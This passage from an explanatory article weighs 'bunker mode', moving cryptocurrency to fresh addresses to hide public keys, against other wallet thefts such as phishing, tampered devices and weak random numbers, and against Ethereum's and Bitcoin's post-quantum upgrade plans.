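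Babbush and colleagues warn that a quantum computer could recover this secret from public data by solving a single discrete logarithm problem. An attacker could then convince validators that data is available when it isn't, stall rollups and demand a ransom. The weakness would last until Ethereum held a new ceremony. If an AI-discovered method could recover the secret in a week, a new ceremony on the same curve would protect Ethereum for only another week. A lasting fix requires a different scheme, and the known post-quantum alternatives need more bandwidth and storage.

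Rollups carry far more payments than Ethereum itself. If they stalled, some of their users would compete for space on the main network while frightened holders were trying to empty their accounts. This makes Ben-Sasson's warning about fees plausible, and small holders might be unable to afford a transfer that bunker mode requires.

Ben-Sasson has a commercial interest here, since StarkWare's proof systems rely on hashes. But Babbush and colleagues also conclude that a quantum attacker would have more targets on Ethereum than on Bitcoin.

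An AI-discovered method is less certain to break all these targets. BLS and KZG use a different curve from Ethereum's wallets, so a method that worked only on the wallets' curve would not break them. A more general method might break all of them. Constantin reports that the NSA's list of things to look for includes pairing-based cryptography, which covers both BLS and KZG, but the Ethereum Foundation has said that the blockchain itself is safe.

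### Banks, websites and software updates

Lindell pointed to the wider damage that broken signatures would cause to show how much Drake was assuming. A browser checks that a certificate authority has signed a bank's certificate, so someone who could forge that signature could run a convincing copy of the bank's website. Phones and computers also check a signature before they install an update. According to Torpey's account of Lindell's argument, criminals could therefore distribute malware as a banking app or even a whole operating system.

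A slow method of breaking keys could do more harm here than in crypto, because some keys protect far more than one person's money. A certificate authority may vouch for millions of websites, and a large software company may sign updates for hundreds of millions of devices, so breaking even 52 such keys a year would be a disaster.

Banks and software companies could recover faster than Bitcoin, though. A browser maker can stop trusting a certificate authority's key, and a bank can reverse fraudulent payments, but changing Bitcoin's rules requires broad agreement among people who run the network independently.

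Share prices in December suggest that investors saw this difference. On the day bitcoin fell by almost 14%, London's main share index rose to near a record high, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq recovered from its early losses during the morning, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). Caputo and colleagues report that cybersecurity companies' shares soared that week. Investors would hardly have kept buying if they had expected banks and software companies to suffer as badly as crypto.

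The objection is therefore a good reason for governments and companies to replace old signatures quickly. But it does little to justify leaving coins under an exposed key, because people whose bank is in trouble have just as much need to protect their other savings.

### Is a precaution useless if it can fail?

Bunker mode would not help a holder whose coins had become worthless, but a precaution can be worthwhile even if it fails in the worst case. Its value depends on how likely it is that signatures break but hidden coins keep some value, and on how much hiding them would help in that case.

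Suppose p is the chance of such a break, t is the chance that thieves would then take a particular holder's coins if the key were exposed, and v is the share of today's value that the coins would keep. The expected benefit of hiding them, as a share of their current value, is

p × t × v

Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 2% and v is 40%. For an exchange reserve that thieves would attack early, t might be 50%. The benefit is then 0.4%, or about $63 million on the $15.8 billion that Binance moved. For someone with $20,000, t might be 0.1%, which makes the benefit about 16 cents, compared with the $2.50 Lena paid for her extra steps on Ethereum.

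Qureshi is in effect arguing that v is close to zero. If v were 1%, the benefit to the exchange would shrink to 0.01% of its reserve, or about $1.6 million. That is still far more than the network fees, but a one-in-10,000 chance of losing the whole reserve during the move would cancel that benefit. The objection changes little for most small holders, because the move isn't worth it for them even at the higher value of v.

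For a holder who is convinced that any break would destroy the value of all coins, it is more sensible to own fewer coins than to rely on bunker mode or leave the coins where they are. Hiding the key is meant for coins that someone has decided to keep.

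## Which thefts would bunker mode not stop?

Thieves usually take coins by obtaining the secret words from which a wallet computes its private keys, or by persuading the owner to sign a payment. Neither method requires breaking a signature. Critics objected in October, in general terms, that bunker mode does nothing against such thefts. Some of the best evidence for this emerged later, during a bad autumn for hardware wallet makers.

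### Stealing without breaking a key

Suppose Maria has followed all the advice so far. Her 10 bitcoin are at a fresh address in a new account, and no company has the account's xpub. A thief therefore can't begin an attack that requires her public key.

However, a thief who types her 12- or 24-word recovery phrase into another wallet app gets the private keys for every account in her wallet, including those for addresses she hasn't used yet. The new account therefore protects her against the company that had her old xpub, but not against someone who has the phrase.

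*Crypto Wallet Support Scams* (Stone, 2026) describes thieves who pose as a wallet company's help desk and ask for these words. Stone cites the research firm Chainalysis, which found that impersonation scams grew by more than 1,400% in 2025.

A thief can also steal Maria's coins without her phrase by getting her to sign a payment, either by disguising what it does or giving her a false reason to make it. The Bitcoin network checks that the signature is valid for the address, but it can't check whether Maria understood what she was signing. Her signature also reveals the public key, but this no longer matters because the same transaction takes the coins.

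On Ethereum, owners can also sign a permission that lets someone else's program collect their tokens, as Lena did when she repaid her loan. IntelFusions' *70 fake crypto sites bait users with bogus rewards votes* (2026) reports that the security company Malwarebytes found more than 70 websites that imitated crypto projects and invited visitors to vote on the date of a rewards payout. There was no vote, and the button instead opened a request to connect a wallet, the first step towards asking for access to the visitor's tokens.

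Bunker mode gives some accidental protection. A permission that Lena signed with her old account doesn't cover a new one, so the thief can't use it to take tokens she moves there in time. If she follows Drake's rule strictly, she also won't sign anything on such a website with her new account, but a good scam gives her a reason to break the rule.

The table shows when moving helps.

| What the thief has | Does a fresh address from the same recovery phrase help? | Does a new wallet with a new phrase help? |
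|---|---|---|
| A slow method of breaking exposed keys | Yes | Yes |
| The old recovery phrase | No | Yes |
| Permission to collect tokens from the old Ethereum account | Yes, if the owner moves them in time | Yes, if the owner moves them in time |
| An implant in the owner's device | No | Only if the owner sets it up on a sound device |
| The owner's trust | No | No |

### Customer lists and false alarms

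The customer lists of wallet companies are ideal for a thief who wants recovery phrases, because they let the thief reach people who have them. On 9 September 2026, an intruder broke into Brevo, the email service that the Czech hardware wallet maker Trezor used for its newsletter. According to Trezor's *Security incident at Brevo, our third-party email provider*, the intruder sent a false security alert from Trezor's own account to about 347,000 subscribers. The alert warned of a fault in how the wallets generate random numbers and linked to an app that asked for the recovery phrase.

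Trezor disabled the link within 20 minutes, but 2,500 people, about one recipient in 139, had already clicked on it. Clicking alone did no harm, and the company did not say how many people then entered their phrase. It could not confirm whether the intruder had also copied the list, so it is treating all the addresses as known to thieves.

Moving coins to an unused address in the same wallet would not have protected anyone who entered the phrase, because the thief would have had the private key for that address too. Trezor told those people to move their funds immediately to a new wallet with a new phrase, but someone who had read about bunker mode might have switched addresses within the old wallet instead.

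A shop's records show what its customers bought and where they live, whereas a newsletter needs only an email address. Records of Trezor buyers leaked in September and again in November. In October, customer records also leaked from Keystone, another maker of hardware wallets. Harrison (2026) reports in *Keystone to destroy almost 19,000 wallets after device key leak* that the company detected an intruder on its website on 20 October and told customers four days later. The intruder had obtained names, contact details, delivery addresses and order details. Keystone counted almost 26,000 buyers' records, plus about 13,000 from unfinished purchases.

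About 18 hours before Keystone's announcement, a customer reported a call from a scammer who knew the details of their order. The customer said they had bought the device in 2024. Keystone had promised to delete shipping data after 180 days, but it admitted that its deletion tool had not worked reliably.

The intruder also took the key that Keystone uses to confirm that a device is genuine. With that key, a thief might be able to make a counterfeit wallet that passes the company's check. Keystone therefore stopped shipping, decided to destroy almost 19,000 unsold devices, and will use a new key for the next ones. The stolen key does not control any coins, so the theft did not put existing owners' money at direct risk. But it weakened a check that people rely on when they set up a new wallet, as many would do before moving into bunker mode.

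Two brands that critics of bunker mode favour had phishing incidents in October. Foundation, which Zach Herbert co-founded, found that someone had used its official domain to send more than 20,000 phishing emails. On 11 October, someone posted a phishing link from the X account of Coldcard, a Bitcoin-only wallet brand with 67,000 followers there. In both cases, checking that the message came from the company's real domain or account would not have exposed the scam.

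Official app stores don't guarantee safety either. *Fake Crypto Apps* (Stone, 2026) reports that in April, a fake version of the app for Ledger, Trezor's main competitor, took about $9.5 million from roughly 50 people before Apple removed it from the Mac App Store. Fake wallet apps usually steal recovery phrases, and if this one did, fresh addresses would not have protected the victims.

### Compromised devices

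Owners who never type their recovery phrase into a website can still have it stolen if someone has tampered with their hardware wallet. On 9 October, two days after Drake's post, Ledger owners in Southeast Asia began reporting that their wallets were empty. Markovic (2026), in *Trezor warns some of its wallets may hide a seed-stealing implant*, writes that all the cases Ledger confirmed involved devices from one reseller, CryptoBilis, and Ledger found an unauthorised implant in one of them. Researchers who traced the coins put the losses at more than $93 million.

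Mark Karpelès, the former head of the failed exchange Mt. Gox, found a similar circuit board in a Ledger he had bought in Malaysia. He said it reads the recovery phrase from the screen when the device displays it to the owner, then transmits it. Hiding the public key does not prevent this theft, because the thief has the phrase before the wallet receives any coins.

On 28 October a customer in Indonesia told Trezor that his Safe 5, a current model he had bought from CryptoBilis in August, contained an extra board with a mobile network module and an antenna. Trezor warned other buyers before receiving the device because it considered the report credible and thought that waiting for laboratory tests would leave them exposed. It told anyone who had bought a Trezor from CryptoBilis since March to move to a new wallet with a new phrase. Restoring the old phrase on a different device would not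 help, because the thief may already have it.

The Indonesian customer lost nothing because he had moved his funds elsewhere before he found the board. No other CryptoBilis customer had reported a theft to Trezor by 2 November.

Zetter (2026), in *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants*, describes a different kind of tampering. The hardware specialist Joe Grand examined two older Trezor models that people had bought from unauthorised sellers through Facebook Marketplace and a TikTok shop. Someone had replaced the main chip in each. A proper wallet picks a 12-word phrase at random from 2^128 possibilities, but these devices picked from about a dozen that the attackers had chosen in advance. One owner became suspicious when about $50 disappeared.

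Bunker mode could make matters worse for someone who buys a hardware wallet that contains an implant. Suppose someone has 5 bitcoin at an old address with an exposed public key, and nobody else has the recovery phrase. Worried about AI, the owner buys a second hardware wallet and moves everything to a fresh address on it. If the new wallet contains an implant, the coins were safer at the old address, because no one is known to be able to break the exposed key.

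Thieves could steal from Coldcard users without tampering with their devices, because a flaw in how the devices generated random numbers weakened the keys and left far fewer possibilities to try. Suspected thefts total 1,367 bitcoin, worth about $110 million at the late October price. This is consistent with Harrison's estimate of over $200 million in combined losses from the Coldcard flaw and the tampered Ledgers.

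Fresh addresses may have given some owners more time, since Nunchuk thought coins with visible public keys were in the most danger. But a thief who guesses a weak phrase gets the private keys to every address made from it, including new ones. To be safe in the long term, owners needed a new phrase generated from a source of good random numbers.

### Quantum warnings as bait

The usual advice is to distrust any unexpected message that urges you to move your coins or update your wallet. A public call for everyone to move their coins makes this advice harder to follow. A recipient who looks up Drake's name will find that a respected researcher did recommend fresh addresses and, in December, that governments had also warned about cryptography. The recipient may then trust the rest of the message, including a false address or a request for the recovery phrase.

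There appear to be no published reports yet of a scam using the name "bunker mode", but thieves have used the threat of quantum computers as a lure several times. In one case, scammers posing as Trezor sent an email with the subject "Quantum Vulnerability Disclosure" that offered an update to fix an invented weakness. They sent it through a comic book editor's hacked newsletter, according to Protos' *Why did I receive a Trezor phishing email from Substack?*, which predates Drake's proposal. The Protos reporter concluded that phishing was a much larger risk than quantum computing for the time being.

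In late April and May 2026, Ledger owners received printed letters about a "Quantum Resistance Security Update", with a QR code that led to a page asking for their recovery phrase. Blockport's *Scam mails target Ledger users with quantum-resistance QR links* reports that the letters named the correct device models and that the senders seem to have used customer data stolen from Ledger in 2020. If so, thieves were still using the leak six years later, and the Keystone and Trezor records could stay dangerous for as long.

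Switzerland's cybersecurity centre (NCSC) described a similar campaign on 18 August in *Week 33* (2026). The letters set a deadline more than two weeks away. Scammers normally demand immediate action, and the agency thought the longer deadline made the letters more believable. Most links on the fake website also led to the wallet company's real pages.

Drake and Buterin's advice not to rush helps against scammers who claim that coins will be gone by the evening, but it helps less against a polite letter that gives the recipient two weeks to prepare.

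New EU rules that were about to close some wallet providers raised the same concern in August. *Scammers pose as watchdogs to exploit EU crypto rule changes* (2026), from the British security think tank RUSI, quoted a warning that the providers' customers would be more exposed to criminals with fake websites who "try to get them to move their money". Those customers at least had a known provider and a published rule. Drake's post drew millions of views, according to Wise, but bunker mode has no official website or support line where an anxious holder can check a message.

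Owners can recognize a scam by comparing it with the real procedure. Moving coins to a fresh address requires an address from the owner's own wallet and a signature. The owner never has to give the recovery phrase to a website, a caller or a newly downloaded "migration" app. An owner setting up a new device may need to enter a phrase on the device itself, and scammers exploit the similarity between that step and their own requests.

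### How much of the objection survives

Drake proposed bunker mode as a defence against an attacker who works out a private key from a public one, not against these other thefts. If the critics mean that bunker mode is useless because phishing exists, they are wrong, since a precaution against one danger isn't a failure just because others exist.

The critics have a better argument about priorities. The tampered Ledgers and the Coldcard flaw together cost owners over $200 million in 2026, while nobody has publicly shown a loss from a broken signature. For an owner with one free afternoon, checking where the device came from, installing updates and making sure nobody else has seen the recovery phrase makes more sense than hiding a public key. Moving to a new phrase on a sound device can serve both purposes, because it hides the public key and also stops a thief who has the old phrase but hasn't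 used it yet.

Even large companies have to decide what is most urgent. On 1 November Binance disclosed that thieves had taken about $6.3 billion from its wallets, which Markovic reports may be the biggest crypto theft on record. The loss equaled about 40% of the value of the bitcoin Binance moved to fresh addresses five weeks later. No public evidence connects the theft with a broken signature. Hiding public keys was still a cheap precaution, but it can't replace any repairs the theft made necessary.

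The move itself also creates opportunities for thieves, besides the owner's own mistakes. A recent fault in Electrum, a Bitcoin wallet app that gets its information about the ledger from outside servers, let a dishonest server replace a user's pending payment with one to the thief. When the user tried to raise the fee, the app presented the false payment for signing. Onchain Diary's *Electrum 4.8.3* reports that two users had noticed the problem and one had lost money before Electrum released a corrected version on 24 October. The thief did not need the private key, and a fresh address would not have prevented the theft.

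In a mass migration, many owners would have to raise the fee on a stuck payment. Bunker mode empties the address with each payment, so a thief who managed to alter one could take all the coins there, whereas an ordinary payment might have involved only some of them.

Exchanges face a similar danger when they move funds out of cold storage. In February 2025, the exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion during a routine transfer from a cold wallet. North Korean hackers had manipulated what Bybit's employees saw, so the employees used valid keys to approve the wrong transaction. An exchange that changes addresses after every withdrawal needs more approvals of this kind, which gives attackers more chances to deceive the people who sign.

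The acceptable added risk depends on the size of the holding. With the illustrative figures used earlier, hiding the key was worth about 16 cents to someone with $20,000, or 1/125,000 of the total. The plan therefore does more harm than good if answering the call to move raises that person's chance of losing everything to a scammer by more than one in 125,000. One in 139 people clicked on the false Trezor alert within 20 minutes. If a similar alert reached this holder only because of the plan, and one in 900 of those who clicked gave up the recovery phrase, the benefit would be gone.

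By the same figures, the benefit for a large exchange reserve is 0.4%, so the added risk would have to exceed one in 250 to cancel it. Careful checks and splitting the reserve among many addresses should keep the risk well below that. Customers also don't need to do anything when an exchange moves its own coins, as Binance told its customers in December, so they can treat any message asking them to take part as a scam.

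The objection is therefore much stronger against a call to the general public than against a request to custodians. The exemption for smaller holders that Basis Desk reported in December fits this distinction, and a holder who knows about it can quickly dismiss any message about bunker mode. But the October post appealed to the whole industry, and a scammer who quotes it has no reason to mention the later exemption.

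## What do the critics want instead?

Drake and his critics agree that hiding public keys behind fresh addresses protects holders only temporarily. A hidden key is still an ECDSA key, and its owner will have to sign with it one day. Drake said in October that holders could leave bunker mode safely only once new signatures existed. He and his critics disagree about how the networks should prepare and what holders should do until then.

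Adam Back sees less urgency than the others. On 2 December, the day of the NSA's warning, he said a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption might be justified but signatures looked less pressing, according to EconoTimes' *Adam Back Questions NSA Push for Quantum-Resistant Standards* (2026). The distinction is sound, because owners can still protect their coins later, while nobody can protect messages that a spy has already recorded. But Bitcoin's last upgrade took three years, so developers who wait for a clear danger may start too late.

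### Qureshi's recovery mode

Haseeb Qureshi proposed an alternative called Cryptographic Recovery Mode, which has one stage before a break and one after. He had at first welcomed Drake's warning as "a very sober call" but later called it "cryptographic doomerism". The two remarks are hard to reconcile as judgments of the risk, but his proposal suggests that he still thought a break worth preparing for.

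In the first stage, owners register a hash-based backup key for their existing accounts. Lena, for example, would have her wallet create a second key that doesn't use elliptic curves, and Ethereum would record that this key belongs to her account. She could keep using the account with the same address, tokens and loan.

The second stage begins only if somebody breaks ECDSA. Ethereum's validators would then enforce the recovery, and control of the account would depend on the registered backup. A thief who had worked out Lena's old private key from the ledger could no longer use it to control her account.

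This is much less work for an active user than bunker mode. Lena registers once and keeps the backup safe, instead of moving all her crypto after each payment. If her wallet computed the backup from her existing recovery phrase, she wouldn't have to write down anything new, but a thief who got the phrase would have both keys.

The plan doesn't protect people who never register, because the validators would have no backup to enforce. They could keep accepting ECDSA signatures from those accounts, which lets thieves take the money, or refuse them, which locks out the owners as well. Late registration can't solve this because once a thief has the private key, the network can't tell the thief's registration from the owner's.

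Somebody also has to decide whether a break has happened. Ethereum has no official with that power, so developers would release software with the recovery switched on, and validators would choose whether to run it. They might have little evidence, since a theft with a recovered key looks like an ordinary payment.

Validators would also have to agree on how weak the cryptography must become before they act. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026) reports that Drake puts today's curves at about 128 bits of security. He thinks no government could break 100 bits, but one might manage 80, and a large GPU cluster about 60. If a discovery cut the figure to 85, some validators would want to act at once and others would see no emergency. Drake thinks a discoverer could prove a break possible without revealing the method, which would at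 least give validators better evidence than rumours. The companies behind the December discoveries have not published such a proof.

### A rescue without registration

Ethereum's researchers had already discussed a plan that doesn't depend on people registering in time. Buterin (2024), in *How to hard-fork to save most users' funds in a quantum emergency*, started from the fact that most wallets produce private keys by hashing something else, usually a secret seed that comes from the recovery phrase. Someone who breaks the signature learns the private key but can't reverse the hashes to find the seed, so the owner still knows something the thief doesn't.

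After a break, the network would take these steps:

1. Cancel all blocks from the first one in which large-scale theft is clearly happening.
2. Stop accepting ordinary ECDSA payments.
3. Allow payments from smart accounts, if Ethereum doesn't support them directly by then.
4. Let each owner prove knowledge of a secret that hashes to the private key for their address, and give the account a new rule for checking signatures.

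The proof in the last step is a STARK, which relies on hashes and here keeps the secret hidden. STARKs are large, so Buterin suggested combining many owners' proofs into one.

One reader objected in the discussion below the post that by then nobody could tell a thief from an owner. That is true if the owner can show only a signature, but an owner can also prove knowledge of the seed from which the private key was derived. The plan fails for an owner whose private key was a plain random number, as in some early wallets, because there is no earlier secret to prove.

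The first step may be the hardest to accept, because it would undo honest payments too. If an exchange bought 100 ether from a customer for dollars and the network then cancelled that day's blocks, the customer would have both the ether and the dollars. The longer thefts went unnoticed, the more honest payments the network would have to undo. If it cancelled nothing, it would save only the accounts that thieves hadn't reached. Qureshi's plan has the same gap between the first theft and when validators act, and a registered backup doesn't by itself recover money already stolen.

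### Signing without elliptic curves

Eli Ben-Sasson pointed out that holders will need new kinds of wallets before they can spend safely again. Today's wallets sign payments with ECDSA, and if ECDSA were broken, a valid signature would no longer show that the owner had approved a payment.

The simplest replacement dates from the 1970s. A wallet picks 256 pairs of random numbers and publishes a hash of each number. To sign a payment, it hashes the payment into 256 bits and reveals one number from each pair, the first if the corresponding bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed numbers and comparing the results with the published hashes. To sign a different payment, a forger needs some of the numbers that are still secret, and can get them only by reversing the hash function.

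A second signature from the same pairs would reveal more of the numbers and could allow forgery, so the wallet can use each set of pairs only once, much like an address in bunker mode. Newer schemes in the SPHINCS family avoid this limit by placing an enormous number of small keys under one short public key, which lets the owner sign many payments from one address.

Ethereum's developers are testing a version called leanSPHINCS. The main drawback is the size of its signatures. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Quantum-Resistant Account Plan Needs Compatible Wallets* (2026) puts each one at roughly 7,740 bytes, compared with 65 for an ordinary Ethereum signature. Ethereum currently charges at least 40 gas per byte for payments that carry a lot of data, so the signature would add about 310,000 gas. At 3 December prices, that gas cost $1.22, compared with 8 cents for a simple payment.

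Ben-Sasson's point still holds, because no wallet in use supports leanSPHINCS. A smart account can in principle check leanSPHINCS signatures with its own program, so wallet makers don't have to wait for a change to Ethereum's rules. But EconoTimes notes that existing accounts would not be protected automatically. Owners would have to move to a compatible wallet while their old signatures could still be trusted.

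### Hashes or lattices?

Post-quantum signatures can use *lattices* instead of hashes. Lattices are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is easy in two dimensions, but as far as anyone knows it is extremely hard in hundreds. Two of the US government's main post-quantum standards rely on lattices, ML-KEM for setting up encrypted connections and ML-DSA for signatures. The smallest ML-DSA signatures take 2,420 bytes, less than a third of the size of leanSPHINCS signatures.

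Buterin nevertheless doubts that lattice schemes are a safe alternative. Practical lattice schemes keep keys short by using grids with a repeating algebraic pattern. As with elliptic curves, the worry is that an AI that is good at mathematics might find a way to exploit this structure. Drake also considers lattices and other algebraic cryptography especially vulnerable to AI.

This worry gained some support on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers of machine-checked results from an internal Claude model, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices in *quasi-polynomial* time, where earlier attacks needed exponential time.

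The difference is in how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, n. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps and the new one takes

2^(c × (log₂ n)²)

where c is a constant that depends on the details of the method. The table shows the number of steps for two sizes.

| n | Old attack | New attack, c = 3 | New attack, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^256 | 2^300 | 2^100 |
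| 4,096 | 2^1,024 | 2^432 | 2^144 |

When c is 3, the new attack is slower than the old one at the smaller size but much faster at the larger one. A result of this kind can therefore be a major theoretical advance without harming any system in use. It becomes dangerous if someone lowers c, and Drake notes that later work on an attack has usually reduced such constants.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, took a similarly balanced view in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It found that the attack, which would need a large quantum computer, does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. It expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography.

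Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, stressed that the result concerns a new generation of schemes, not the current ones. This is right for coins, since neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum uses lattices to sign payments. The result matters to holders mainly because it affects which schemes are chosen to replace the current ones. Drake thinks it might have changed which schemes the US standards agency selected if it had appeared earlier.

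The best argument for hash-based signatures is that the networks need secure hash functions anyway. ECDSA and ML-DSA both hash the message before signing it, and both blockchains use hashes to link their blocks. Lattice-based signatures would also require certain lattice problems to be hard, which is a second assumption that hash-based signatures avoid. Nobody has proved that hash functions are secure either, so this choice reduces the risk without removing it. It also makes signatures larger.

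### Ethereum's plan

Ethereum has only recently chosen hashes for every part of its system. In mid-2026, *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum*, a page on the network's website, still listed lattices as one of two leading candidates for protecting rollup data. On 23 November the Ethereum Foundation made defence against quantum computers and AI its top development priority and set out a plan to use hashes throughout, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). The proposed upgrade, which Drake calls PQAI for "post-quantum, post-AI", would replace three things.

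| Part of Ethereum | Scheme today | Planned replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from accounts | ECDSA | Hash-based signatures such as leanSPHINCS |
| Validators' votes | BLS | leanXMSS, a hash-based scheme for validators |
| Data from rollups | KZG | Sampling that relies on hashes |

The votes are a difficult engineering problem. Ethereum can merge the BLS signatures of hundreds of thousands of validators into one, but there is no obvious way to do this with hash-based signatures, which are also about 3,000 bytes each instead of 96. The developers are therefore building leanVM, a program that checks a large batch of signatures and produces a short proof that it has done so. According to the website, this cuts the data by a factor of 250. Drake wants every part of the upgrade to be formally verified, with a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification.

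The website describes the ceremony behind KZG as secure even against a later quantum attack, as long as one participant destroyed their share of the secret. That contradicts the warning from Babbush and colleagues. They have the better argument, because destroying shares doesn't help if an attacker can recover the whole secret without them.

Accounts should come first. On 3 December, developers dropped FOCIL from an upgrade called Hegotá so they could concentrate on post-quantum work. FOCIL would have let validators force censored payments into blocks. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026) reports that all six teams that write the relevant software agreed. Another call still has to ratify the decision. Developers are choosing between March or April 2027 and June or July.

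Hegotá's main feature is now EIP-8141, or Frame Transactions. It divides a payment into steps. One step runs the account's own program for checking the signature, so an account can adopt a new kind of signature without a change to the network's rules. Two smaller proposals that the foundation supports would let an ordinary account become a full smart account at the same address and then disable its old key. If developers include both, Lena could keep her address and her loan. As of early December, they had not settled the full contents of Hegotá.

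The complete change will take much longer. In September the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) set a target of December 2029 for all three parts. Meeting it means completing five more upgrades after Glamsterdam, which is tentatively due on 26 January 2027, at an average of about seven months each. Ethereum's last five upgrades, including Glamsterdam, will have averaged more than ten months each. At that pace, the fifth upgrade after Glamsterdam would arrive in 2031.

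The foundation's fallback is a minimum version in the third upgrade after Glamsterdam, which would keep Ethereum running with reduced guarantees. At the old pace, that upgrade would arrive in the second half of 2029. Drake has proposed December 2028 for the whole change, and the foundation will review its timetable in January. Dropping features such as FOCIL should speed up the work, but Basis Desk reports that developers consider the change more complex than the Merge, Ethereum's switch from miners to validators in 2022.

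The move will be voluntary for account owners. The Ethereum Foundation's post-quantum team promises gradual migration without a "flag day", a date on which everybody has to switch at once. This spares people a rush, but accounts whose owners do nothing will remain under ECDSA. The community has not decided what to do about them. The foundation estimates that dormant accounts with exposed keys hold only about 0.1% of Ethereum's funds. In Bitcoin, very old coins that may be lost make up more than 8% of the supply.

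### Bitcoin's draft

Bitcoin's best-known proposal, BIP-360, is much narrower. A Taproot address shows a public key and can also contain a hidden list of other conditions for spending. BIP-360 would add a similar type of address without the key. The ledger would show only a hash of the list, and the spender would reveal just the condition that applies.

BIP-360 doesn't include a new signature scheme. Until Bitcoin added one, owners would still sign with elliptic-curve keys and reveal their public keys when they did. The proposal would therefore give users of Taproot's features about the same protection that older hashed addresses already provide, which makes it closer to bunker mode than to a replacement for it. It would be more useful in the longer term if a later upgrade added new signatures, because an owner could then list an elliptic-curve key for use now and a hash-based key for use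 if elliptic-curve signatures were broken.

BIP-360 was still a draft in December 2026, with no date for adoption. Bitcoin also has less room for large signatures. A block can hold about 7,000 simple payments, but fewer than 500 if each carried a 7,740-byte signature. Developers will have to find smaller signatures, enlarge the blocks, combine many signatures into one proof or accept far fewer payments.

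### Does bunker mode compete with these plans?

| Option | When holders could use it | Who must act | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunker mode | Now | Each holder | Payments in transit, if a break is fast; the network's own cryptography |
| Hash-based smart accounts on Ethereum | When wallet makers support them | Wallet makers, then each holder | Accounts that don't move; the network's own cryptography |
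| Ethereum's full upgrade | 2028 or 2029, by current targets | Developers, validators and holders | Accounts that don't switch |
| Qureshi's recovery mode | No date | Developers, validators and holders who register | Unregistered accounts; money stolen before validators act |
| Buterin's emergency plan | After a break, once the software exists | Developers and validators, then each holder | Keys that don't come from a hashed secret |
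| BIP-360 | No date | Bitcoin's developers and users | Payments in transit; coins at other exposed addresses |

Bunker mode is the only option in the table that a holder can use today without waiting for anyone else. Drake estimates that freely available AI models are about nine months behind the unreleased ones. If that is right and a company found a usable attack in the autumn of 2026, others could potentially repeat it by the summer of 2027. Hegotá might arrive just in time for Ethereum accounts, if wallets were ready too, but Ethereum's full upgrade and new signatures for Bitcoin would arrive too late.

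Bunker mode is therefore mostly a temporary measure until upgrades arrive. An exchange can hide the keys of its reserves this month and move the coins to hash-based addresses when those exist. The risk of using bunker mode in the meantime depends on which upgrade a holder is waiting for. For the holder in the earlier example who pays someone once a month, the total risk of a fatal mistake would be about 3% over six months, but about 16% if the wait lasted until December 2029.

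The plans can also conflict. If Qureshi's registration required an ordinary signature from the account, registering a fresh address would reveal the public key that its owner had been hiding. The owner would give up protection that works now for a recovery that depends on validators acting in time. It would make sense for the owner of a large reserve that rarely moves to keep the key hidden until the recovery rules were in force. Lena's account is already exposed and she uses it all the time, so she would lose nothing by registering on the first day.
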